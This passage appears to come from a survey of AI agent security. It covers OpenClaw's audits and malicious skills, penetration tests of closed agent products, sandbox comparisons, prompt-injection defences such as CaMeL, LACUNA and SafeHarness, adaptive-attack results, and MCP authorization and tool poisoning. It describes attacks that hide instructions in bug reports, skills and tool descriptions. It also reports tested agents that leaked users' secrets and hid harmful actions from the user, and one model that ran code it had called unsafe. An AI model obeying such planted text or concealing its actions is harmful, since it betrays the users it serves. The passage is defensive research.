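The security company Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical. The maintainers fixed all those that needed repair in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. Some of the recurring faults resembled the ones Meged found in coding agents, where a check at one step did not hold at the next. Permissions did not always carry over when one agent request led to another, and OpenClaw sometimes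 checked one resource and then acted on a different one.

### Skills and the registry

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that lets OpenClaw do a new task. The project runs a public registry of skills called ClawHub. Pirch and colleagues put the number of skills across all marketplaces at over a million. They also report that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026, though that count doesn't measure how many people installed one.

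Code that comes with a skill runs with the agent's permissions, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes, so it can do harm without exploiting a vulnerability. A skill can also do harm without any code. Its instructions only describe how to reach a goal, and the model decides at run time which tools to call. The same skill can lead to different actions with a different model or task, so a reviewer can't predict exactly what it will do from the file.

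Suppose a skill for preparing expense reports tells the agent to send a copy of every receipt to an "archive" address. The agent uses an email tool that its owner has already permitted, and a virus scanner finds no malicious program in the file. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* notes that conventional security controls look for harmful code and may miss harmful instructions. Such a skill is a supply-chain risk because its author, or someone who steals the author's account, can reach everyone who installs it or accepts an update.

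OpenClaw's own scanner compares a skill's code with a list of dangerous patterns, one line at a time. Dangerous code can easily evade such rules. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's security audit recognised one dangerous function only when the code was laid out in a particular way. VirusTotal's analysis adds a second check on skills. OpenClaw does not itself block dangerous code when someone installs a plugin, which is an extension that runs inside the gateway. An operator can supply a program that allows, warns about or blocks each plugin or skill, but few people installing a personal assistant at home are likely to write one.

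A publisher can add a digital signature to a skill's files using a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the files and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't prove that the publisher is honest, that only the publisher has the key or that the instructions are harmless. If a skill turns out to be malicious, signatures make it easier to find and withdraw everything else signed with the same key.

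A signature also doesn't cover material that a skill downloads after installation. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, OpenClaw and two similar agents ran code downloaded this way. OpenClaw reloads a skill during a session if its main file changes, so a check made only at installation would miss later edits. OpenClaw already has stricter checks for the software it sends to other machines. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, it checks the software's cryptographic fingerprint against a manifest on download and again before every reuse.

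### Penetration tests of closed products

OpenClaw's weaknesses also occur outside hurried open-source projects. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products and found much the same faults, although both had been through stricter development and review. The paper does not name the products.

One was an assistant that read GitHub bug reports and proposed fixes. The testers had its source code and an isolated copy to attack. They hid instructions in the formatting of a bug report, where the assistant could read them but a person looking at the page could not. When the error messages in a report didn't match the project's code, the assistant often relied on the report over the code, so a stranger could influence the fix it proposed.

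The developers had limited the assistant to a list of supposedly safe commands, but some of those commands could start other programs. The testers used them to take control of the container and found that it had access to storage with copies of other repositories. The developers had assumed that an owner who tagged a report for the agent was consenting to anything the agent did, but the owner could not have seen the hidden instructions. The company's monitoring didn't flag the activity, because it came from a trusted internal service.

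The other product let users build their own chatbots and give them tools that ran Python code. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to their server, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also ran users' code without involving the model, so training the model to refuse could not have prevented this. The container placed no limits on outbound connections and kept files between sessions, which could have exposed one user's data to another.

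These two products show that closed development and formal review don't reliably prevent such faults, though two products are too few to tell how common the faults are.

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026 but did not attack the software. The table summarises the defences they listed.

| Part of OpenClaw | Control over access | Isolation | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
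| Gateway, control panel and paired devices | Network binding and pairing | None listed | None listed |
| Direct messages | Pairing | Separate sessions | None listed |
| Group chats | List of permitted senders | Sandbox for public sessions | None listed |
| Plugins | List of permitted plugins | None listed | None listed |
| Tools | List of permitted tools | Container | Formal verification |
| File system | Limits on shared folders | Container | Formal verification |
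| Sessions, browser and network | None listed | Container | Formal verification |
| Authorisation | None listed | None listed | Formal verification |
| Settings | None listed | None listed | Rule-based audit |
| Skills | None listed | None listed | VirusTotal scan |

The table makes OpenClaw look better protected than a typical installation was, because it lists defences that the software offered but did not always turn on. For example, the main session ran outside the containers unless the owner changed the settings. Formal verification means mathematically proving that a design has some stated property, but the repository with OpenClaw's proofs has since disappeared, so it is unclear what they covered. The only safeguard for skills, which strangers write, was a scan.

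### OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw compared

Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent harness should treat its model as an operating system treats an untrusted user, so that its protections hold even when the model does whatever an attacker wants. To see whether agents meet this standard, they tried 16 attacks on each of four agents, mostly with the recommended default settings. They monitored each machine from the kernel to see whether the forbidden action had taken place, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. In 11 of the attacks, the attacker had permission to message the agent. The other five used a malicious skill.

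NEAR AI's IronClaw reimplements the OpenClaw idea with security as the priority. It runs tools in WebAssembly, where they can reach only the agent's workspace and a list of web addresses. NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, leaves OpenClaw unchanged and puts the whole agent in a sandbox. The fourth agent, Nanobot, has a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code, and the researchers turned on its optional sandbox.

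The figures below are successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NemoClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Protection of agent code, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
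| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Sandboxes worked well against attacks on the agent's code, its settings and the owner's secrets. They did much less to separate the people and tasks that share an agent. All four agents revealed one user's secret to another and sent messages to outsiders when an attacker asked them to.

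OpenClaw's default settings put no safeguard between a tool call and the owner's computer. IronClaw's WebAssembly sandbox covers tools that the agent calls directly, but not those it reaches through an MCP server. IronClaw also has only four broad permissions for sandboxed tools, and researchers were able to change its configuration.

NemoClaw's limits apply at the edge of the sandbox, so they protect the computer from the agent but leave activity inside the sandbox largely unchecked. A skill could read another skill's data or overwrite the agent's memory, and can still replace a trusted tool with a different program. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context with only the data it needs, which none of the four agents does.

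OpenClaw's maintainers could object that the 11 messaging attacks assume users who don't trust each other, a setup they have never claimed to support. That objection is fair when one person uses OpenClaw alone, but less convincing when a family or company department shares an agent, because its members may still want to keep their messages private from each other.

The choice of model also affects the results. The main tests used Qwen3.5-122b, an open-weight model. When the researchers repeated the attacks with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 OpenClaw attacks succeeded, but the number for IronClaw fell only from seven to six. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. The OpenClaw results suggest a larger effect, but the researchers did not rewrite those attacks for GPT-5.5, so the effect may be smaller against an attacker who adapts.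 Relying on refusals would still be risky. In one IronClaw test, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret, but a simple prompt injection changed the outcome.

### OpenShell

NemoClaw uses OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents while they run. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes a policy file that takes effect when the sandbox starts and controls access to files and network destinations. If the agent tries to reach an unlisted address, OpenShell intercepts the request, and the operator can approve the address. These controls run outside the agent's process. NemoClaw also filters traffic to the model service and keeps credentials where the agent can't read them directly.

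NemoClaw's standard policy permits access to GitHub, Telegram, ClawHub and npm, a public registry of software packages. In the tests, NemoClaw blocked an arbitrary web request but sent an unauthorised message, probably because the researchers were using Telegram, which the policy permits. Claude Cowork had the same problem with a permitted address.

OpenClaw can also use OpenShell without NemoClaw, as one of several optional sandboxes. Only the tools then run in the sandbox, while the gateway stays on the owner's computer, as OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains. This separates the tools from the gateway's credentials and settings. NemoClaw protects the computer better if the gateway itself has a flaw.

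Outside developers have also tried checking individual actions. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) presents an OpenClaw plugin that allows, denies or asks about each tool call according to written rules. The plugin made the expected decision in 13 of 14 tests, and in the other it blocked a command it should have asked about. Aravind chose the tests and sent the tool calls directly to the software, so the results don't show how well the plugin would work against someone trying to bypass it. Aravind doesn't present it as a replacement for a container or virtual machine.

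### The defaults after OpenClaw 2.0

The maintainers released OpenClaw 2.0 in August 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register, describes easier installation and two new features, a store for secrets and a sandbox for untrusted code. The store did not encrypt secrets on disk, and the sandbox was off by default.

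In September, OpenClaw still ran commands on the owner's computer without a sandbox or approval prompts. An owner who turns on sandboxing gets fairly strong protection. The standard container has no network connection, can't change its system files and runs without administrator rights.

Two other defaults match the failures that Pirch and colleagues found in every agent. An OpenClaw agent running outside a sandbox can read every session on its gateway, including other users' conversations, and an agent with the messaging tool can write to people in other conversations and on other chat services. The maintainers document both defaults and explain how to restrict them. They don't consider shared session access a vulnerability, because everyone on a gateway is supposed to trust everyone else. OpenClaw 2.0 introduced shared cloud sessions, in which several people work with one agent, so more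 owners will have to decide whether their users trust each other that much.

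## CaMeL and rival defences against planted instructions

Sandboxes and permission rules limit the damage once an agent has started to follow an attacker's text. Other defences try to keep the text from steering the agent. Some developers train the model to ignore malicious instructions or add a filter that flags suspicious input. Others build the harness so that untrusted text can't choose the agent's actions, even if the malicious instructions go undetected. The best-known harness of this sort is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

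Defences that try to recognise planted instructions are easier to add to an existing product, because the agent keeps all its tools and can still attempt any task. Developers have reported attack success rates close to zero for many of these defences.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) doubted such figures because most came from tests that used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated attacks. A defence can do well against attacks its developers anticipated and still fail against a new one. A real attacker can also study the defence before writing an attack.

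The researchers, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore attacked 12 defences adaptively. In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes several candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each came to the goal and uses the scores to write the next batch. In most of the automated attacks, a language model wrote or revised the candidates. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

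| Defences | How they work | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra text in the prompt marks what to trust, repeats the user's request or tells the model to refuse harmful ones | Over 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 98% for RPO |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 100% for Circuit Breakers, every case tested for StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
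| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Data Sentinel, MELON | A hidden test task shows whether the input diverts the model | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

The results against fixed attacks had been very different. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of them on AgentDojo, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates an assistant with email, banking, travel and workplace chat tools and plants instructions in the tools' output.

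Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. Some presented the harmful step as a routine procedure that the user's task required. A filter that blocked such text would also block real company procedures, and the filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

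The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers mostly tested each one on its developer's own benchmark. RPO and Circuit Breakers also address a different problem, in which the user is the attacker. The automated attacks on filters used the filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not be able to see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but don't treat them as proof that a system is secure.

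CaMeL was not among the 12 defences tested, although five of the paper's 14 authors had also worked on CaMeL. The study is strong evidence against relying on recognition, but it doesn't show how CaMeL would fare against the same attackers.

### The 13-model competition

Developers also train their main models to resist planted instructions. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several AI developers to test this training. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

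Each of the 41 scenarios placed an agent partway through an ordinary task and gave the attacker control of one piece of outside material. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

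Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Agents that called ordinary tools were easier to hijack (4.8%) than those that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). More capable models were not reliably safer. Attack success correlated only weakly with scores on a difficult science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The developer's training seemed to matter more than capability.

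Because of the concealment rule, these rates understate how often models took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those cases its reply failed the concealment test. The most robust models carried out the attacker's action in 1% to 3% of attempts.

Other features of the competition favoured the attackers. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. The rates therefore apply to bare models rather than finished products. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models were among the most robust, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

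Many attacks also worked on more than one model. When the researchers reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One group of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training the model isn't enough and that developers also need harnesses that keep untrusted text from controlling the agent.

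Gray Swan has since repeated the competition with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a separate three-week contest that offers large prizes for attacks on production harnesses. Reflection co-sponsors that contest. The contest's results could show how much the surrounding software adds to security, which the first competition did not test.

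### Repeated attempts

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. An attacker needs only one success, and repeated attempts make one more likely. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give a chance of about 63%.

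| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 1%, a developer would need an attack success rate of about one in 100,000 per attempt. This helps explain why Nasr and colleagues reported much higher percentages than the competition did. They mostly measured how often a long search ended in a working attack, while the competition included every failed attempt in its total.

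Real attempts are not independent, however, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Suppose one attack text in every 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who sends the same text 100 times has only a 1% chance of succeeding. The 63% figure applies to an attacker who sends 100 different texts, each chosen at random. The competition showed some of this pattern, since the attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when the researchers reran them on the same model.

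Scenarios also differ in difficulty. If attacks never succeed in half of them and succeed 2% of the time in the other half, the average success rate is again 1%. But the chance that 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario include at least one success falls to about 43%. This may partly explain why nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

The calculation underestimates the risk to the defender because attackers learn. They drop texts that fail and improve those that nearly work, as in the adaptive attacks. In the competition, total successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts, but several models were hit by sudden runs of them, which probably began when someone found a good method and reused it.

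Because strong attacks often work on several models, an attacker can also test thousands of texts privately on other models and send the victim only the best one. The victim's logs would then show a single attempt, whose chance of success would be much higher than 1%. The 63% figure therefore illustrates why a low average rate is not enough, and is not a forecast for a particular product.

### CaMeL step by step

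A model that reads untrusted text may sometimes obey instructions planted in it, and CaMeL limits what can happen when it does. Willison had already proposed splitting the work between two models so that the one reading untrusted text could not act (*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, 2023). CaMeL adds a way to track the data passing between them.

A privileged model plans the task but has no access to the contents of emails or documents, as TechSpot explains. A quarantined model reads those contents but has no tools and no memory. The plan is a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter that runs it records where each piece of data came from.

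Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a draft contract to the address in Maria's latest email.

1. **Plan.** The privileged model sees the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a program that fetches Maria's latest email, extracts an address, opens the contract and sends it to that address. It does this before anyone has opened the email.
2. **Extraction.** The interpreter fetches the email and gives its text to the quarantined model, which may return only an email address.
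3. **Labels.** The interpreter labels the address as coming from an outside email. It labels the contract as coming from the user's private files and notes who may read it.
4. **Policy check.** Before the email tool runs, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might allow a private file to go only to an address the user typed or to someone who already has access. If the address from the email meets neither condition, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

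Suppose an attacker plants text in the email telling the assistant to forward all the user's passwords. The privileged model never receives this text. The text may mislead the quarantined model, but that model has no tool for forwarding anything, and the program has no forwarding step.

The attacker could instead trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's own address. Every step of the plan would then run as written, but the contract would go to the attacker. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so the policy check has to stop it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL's labels are meant to catch.

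The policy also stops the message when Maria's address is genuine, because the rule is based on where the address came from, not whether it is correct. The user then has to look at the address and decide whether to approve it. This request is more specific than most permission prompts, but a user who habitually clicks "approve" could still send the contract to an attacker.

### Results and gaps

In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its protections on, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the detailed security results. One of 949 attack trials succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini-high as the model, and none did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

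Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". The policy check is ordinary code, which is much of its appeal. An email's wording can't make the interpreter treat an address as coming from the user, so CaMeL can block attacks whose wording nobody anticipated, as long as the policy covers the harmful action.

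Later tests show how much CaMeL's security depends on that policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a competing design, reran CaMeL with the policy checks off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became much less useful. Developers of a rival have a reason to emphasise this drawback, but CaMeL's own results also varied greatly between models. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, it completed 74.3% with o4-mini-high and 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

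Some attacks change data without giving any instruction, for example by adding text that the model mistakes for a trusted part of a record. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested 108 such attacks on AgentDojo, and 23.1% succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode. None succeeded against its strict mode, which also tracks when an untrusted value influences which steps of the program run. The researchers had extended CaMeL's policies for these tests and warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

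CaMeL also has to trust the user's request. If the user asks the assistant to pay a bill in a file where an attacker has changed the account number, paying the attacker still follows the user's request. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL is not designed to stop this kind of attack. In another test with the policy checks off, a user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that would carry out any commands in the file, which again let untrusted text control the agent. A harmful prompt that the user pastes in, like the one in Anthropic's test with an employee, would also become part of the plan.

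CaMeL also does not guarantee that an answer is true. If a planted passage makes the quarantined model write a false summary and the summary goes only to the user, the policy has no later tool call to block.

Agents that operate a screen are even harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to them, but a fake cookie notice could still trick an agent into clicking the wrong thing. The researchers tried having two models cross-check what was on the screen. A narrow check missed other kinds of deception, and a broad one raised too many false alarms.

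A sandbox remains useful alongside CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL can check data passing through a channel the sandbox permits, such as email. The paper also criticises the choice of Python, because some Python features make it hard to determine in advance where data will go.

### LACUNA

LACUNA, from the Swiss university EPFL, avoids that problem by having the model write in Scala, a language whose compiler can check much more before a program runs. The developer writes an ordinary program with gaps for the model to fill, each with a task in plain English and a required type of result, such as a list of whole numbers. When the program reaches a gap, the model writes the missing code, and the compiler checks all of it. If any part fails, none of the code runs, and the model gets the error messages and tries again.

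LACUNA also has an optional setting that limits what the model's code can do. Under this setting, the code can read a file or open a network connection only if it has a capability, a value in the program that permits that kind of action. The developer chooses which capabilities are available at each gap. If the developer allows file reading but no network connection at a gap, the code can read a private document but cannot send it anywhere, even if planted text has taken over the model.

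Zhao and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks against LACUNA and compared the results with CaMeL's published figures. The table combines their results for banking, office work, workplace chat and travel, weighting each by its number of trials.

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed | Successful attacks in 949 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 45% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 57% | 7 |
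| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 76% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 59% | 1 |

Neither design is clearly more useful, since LACUNA did better with one model and CaMeL with the other. The researchers themselves adapted the tasks and gave each agent only the capabilities it needed. A less careful developer might grant more, and the compiler would not prevent it.

LACUNA also can't stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task needs. In the contract example, the code must be able to send email, but that permission doesn't specify who should receive it. The compiler can confirm that the recipient is text, but the attacker's address passes that check as well as Maria's does.

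LACUNA also does worse on ordinary work, when there are no attacks. On 392 simulated customer-service tasks, it completed 76.0%, while the same model using standard tool calls completed 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par", which is hard to accept for a gap of 14 percentage points. With a weaker model, the figures were 29.1% and 33.2%. The researchers suspect that models write Scala less well than Python because they have seen less of it in training. The protections also rely on an experimental feature of Scala and on a safe mode that closes known ways around the compiler's checks.

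### SafeHarness

SafeHarness combines recognition with limits on the agent. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, place a layer of protection at each of four points in the agent loop:

- **Inform** filters incoming text, including tool output, and labels it with its source and level of trust.
- **Verify** checks each proposed tool call with fixed rules. If the risk is unclear, a second model judges the call and, if necessary, considers whether planted text caused it.
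- **Constrain** sorts tools into five levels of risk and issues permissions that expire after a set time or number of uses. It also detects changes to a tool's description.
- **Correct** saves copies of the agent's files and memory. After an attack, it restores the last copy and withdraws the riskiest tools until the agent has behaved safely for a while.

The layers share information. If Inform marks some text as untrusted, for instance, Verify examines the next action more closely.

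Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks under five types of attack, using DeepSeek-V3.2 in several kinds of harness. The table shows the results with the model's extended reasoning off.

| Harness | Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks with a meaningful response | Attacked tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | None | 49.2% | 95.3% | 45.6% |
| One agent | Safety instructions in the prompt | 38.7% | 94.7% | 55.7% |
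| One agent | SafeHarness | 26.4% | 94.3% | 67.5% |
| An agent and a critic | None | 39.4% | 86.5% | 48.1% |
| An agent and a critic | Safety instructions in the prompt | 29.2% | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| An agent and a critic | SafeHarness | 20.2% | 77.9% | 59.4% |

SafeHarness roughly halved the attacks' success rate, but more than a quarter of attacks still worked against the single agent. When a second agent, called a critic, reviewed each action, SafeHarness blocked more attacks than written safety instructions did, but the agent safely completed slightly fewer of the attacked tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop in completed tasks to unsafe work being blocked, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the written instructions also reduced successful attacks and left more tasks completed.

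The test probably overstates how well SafeHarness works, because the tools were simulated and the attacks did not adapt to the defence. Much of Inform and Verify depends on recognising malicious text, and adaptive attackers got past that recognition in all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tried. Constrain's expiring permissions don't depend on a model's judgement, so they should hold up better. Correct can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent email.

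### The cost in usefulness

In June 2025, researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations proposed several designs that, like CaMeL, restrict the agent rather than trying to recognise attacks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes their statement that the designs limit agents and "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Benchmark scores capture only part of the drawbacks, because somebody also has to write the policies and update them as tools change.

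CaMeL also needs better tool documentation. An ordinary agent can call a tool, see the output and work out how to read it, but CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before any output arrives, so it needs an exact description of each tool's output format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the standard descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information and that CaMeL performed poorly without it. The researchers regard adding it as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

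Having to plan in advance is a more basic restriction. An agent that sorts public bug reports can follow a fixed program that reads each report, has the quarantined model choose a category, and attaches the label. Planted text could put a report in the wrong category but couldn't make the agent open a private repository. An agent that fixes the bugs has to read a report, try something, read the error message, and decide what to do next. Its later steps depend on untrusted text, so a plan written at the start can't specify them all. The programmer has to let that text influence the agent's actions, approve the steps one by one, or give the agent a smaller job.

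## The Model Context Protocol: security rules in a shared connection standard

An agent that sorts bug reports or plans meetings needs access to outside services, such as a code host or a calendar. Agents usually connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a specification that Anthropic published in November 2024. The agent in the GitHub theft used an MCP server.

### Hosts, clients and servers

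The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor, and includes the harness. It creates one client for each service. Each client exchanges messages with a server, the program that offers the service's functions to the agent as tools. A local server runs on the user's computer with the user's rights, while a remote server is a web service that anyone on the internet may be able to contact.

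A client can ask a server for its list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, the inputs it needs and a description in ordinary language. The model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call, so whoever writes the server also writes some of the text that steers the agent.

With MCP, a company can write one server to make its product work with five AI applications, instead of the five connectors it might need without a shared protocol. SD Times lists Claude, Cursor, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, VS Code and ChatGPT among the products that adopted the protocol, which include products from Anthropic's rivals. *One Year of MCP* (2025), a post by the project's maintainers, called it the "de-facto standard".

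It also helped that the project publishes software development kits (SDKs), ready-made libraries that handle the protocol's messages for the programmer. The project's blog put downloads of the main SDKs at close to half a billion a month in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems download the same library repeatedly, so the number of developers is far smaller.

### From no login to bound tokens

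Anthropic designed MCP mainly for programs on one computer, and the first version did not require remote servers to check who was calling. The maintainers added rules for these checks as remote servers became more common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the versions up to November 2025, and the project's blog describes the next version.

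| Version | Main security change |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework for authorization over the web |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must say which server a token is for, and servers must check |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves with a document at a web address they control; open registration becomes a fallback |
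| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check which login service answered them, where it identifies itself; open registration is on its way out |

OAuth lets a user authorise one program to act on their account in another without sharing the password. "Open registration" is short for dynamic client registration, which lets a previously unknown client register with the login service automatically.

The specification uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations. In the current version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization "OPTIONAL", so most of the strict clauses that follow apply only if the operator chooses to use it. Researchers sometimes miss this condition. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), for instance, describes OAuth as mandatory for every hosted remote server, which the current text does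 not support.

### A calendar token at the payroll server

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a free afternoon, and the company runs a calendar server that requires authorization.

1. **Discovery.** The client contacts the calendar server without a token. The server refuses and points the client to the company's authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens.
2. **Request.** The client identifies itself and opens the authorization server's page in the employee's browser. Its request names the calendar server's address, in a field defined by an internet standard called RFC 8707. It also contains a value computed from a secret that the client has just generated.
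3. **Approval.** The employee logs in and agrees. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the client checks that the reply came from the server it expected.
4. **Exchange.** The client swaps the code for an access token and sends the secret as proof that it started the process. A thief who had intercepted the code would not have the secret. This protection is called PKCE.
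5. **Use.** The token records the calendar server as its audience, meaning the server it is meant for. The client attaches it to each request, and the calendar server checks it every time.

Suppose an attacker takes over the calendar server, steals the employee's token and presents it to the payroll server. The token is genuine and has not expired, and the payroll server trusts the authorization server that issued it. But the token's audience is the calendar server, so the payroll server must refuse the request. If it skipped this check, the attacker could use the calendar token to see the employee's salary.

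den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* explains the change with a user who searches the web for a travel-planning server and lands on a convincing fake. A fake server could direct the client to a genuine travel company's login page and then try to use the resulting token at the genuine service. Under the RFC 8707 rule, the client asks for a token that names the fake server's address, so the genuine service should reject it.

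The specification also bans token passthrough. If the payroll server needs data from a bank, it has to get its own token from the bank's authorization server and can't forward the one it received from the client.

These rules need support from software that the MCP project doesn't control. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that audience binding works only when the authorization server supports it, though clients must name the intended server even when it doesn't. If the authorization server ignores that name, a payroll server that follows the rules may reject legitimate requests, and its operator would be tempted to turn off the check. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) reports that an audience mismatch blocked requests in one real project, and that servers in others passed tokens on without verifying them.

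A stolen calendar token still works at the calendar server, because anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. The specification recommends short token lifetimes. In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol's roadmap listed a stronger remedy as future work, in which the client proves that it holds a key tied to the token.

### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains instructions aimed at the model. A currency converter's description might tell the model to include the user's recent messages in each request "for accuracy". The user sees a working converter, while whoever wrote the description receives the messages. A malicious OpenClaw skill exploits the model's trust in much the same way. The server can also change a description after the user has approved the tool, which *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) calls a rug-pull attack.

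MCP's authorization rules don't help against tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains manipulative text. The user chose the server, the token has the right audience and the message has the right format, but the protocol does not check what the description means. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them.

The harness can provide more protection by asking for approval again when a tool's description changes, keeping tools from unknown servers away from private data, and restricting where data may go. Filters for planted text are a weaker option, given how poorly the 12 defences held up against adaptive attacks. CaMeL's separation of its two models doesn't remove the problem either, because the privileged model reads the list of tools. A poisoned description could therefore influence the plan itself, leaving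 only the policy check to block harmful actions.

### The confused deputy

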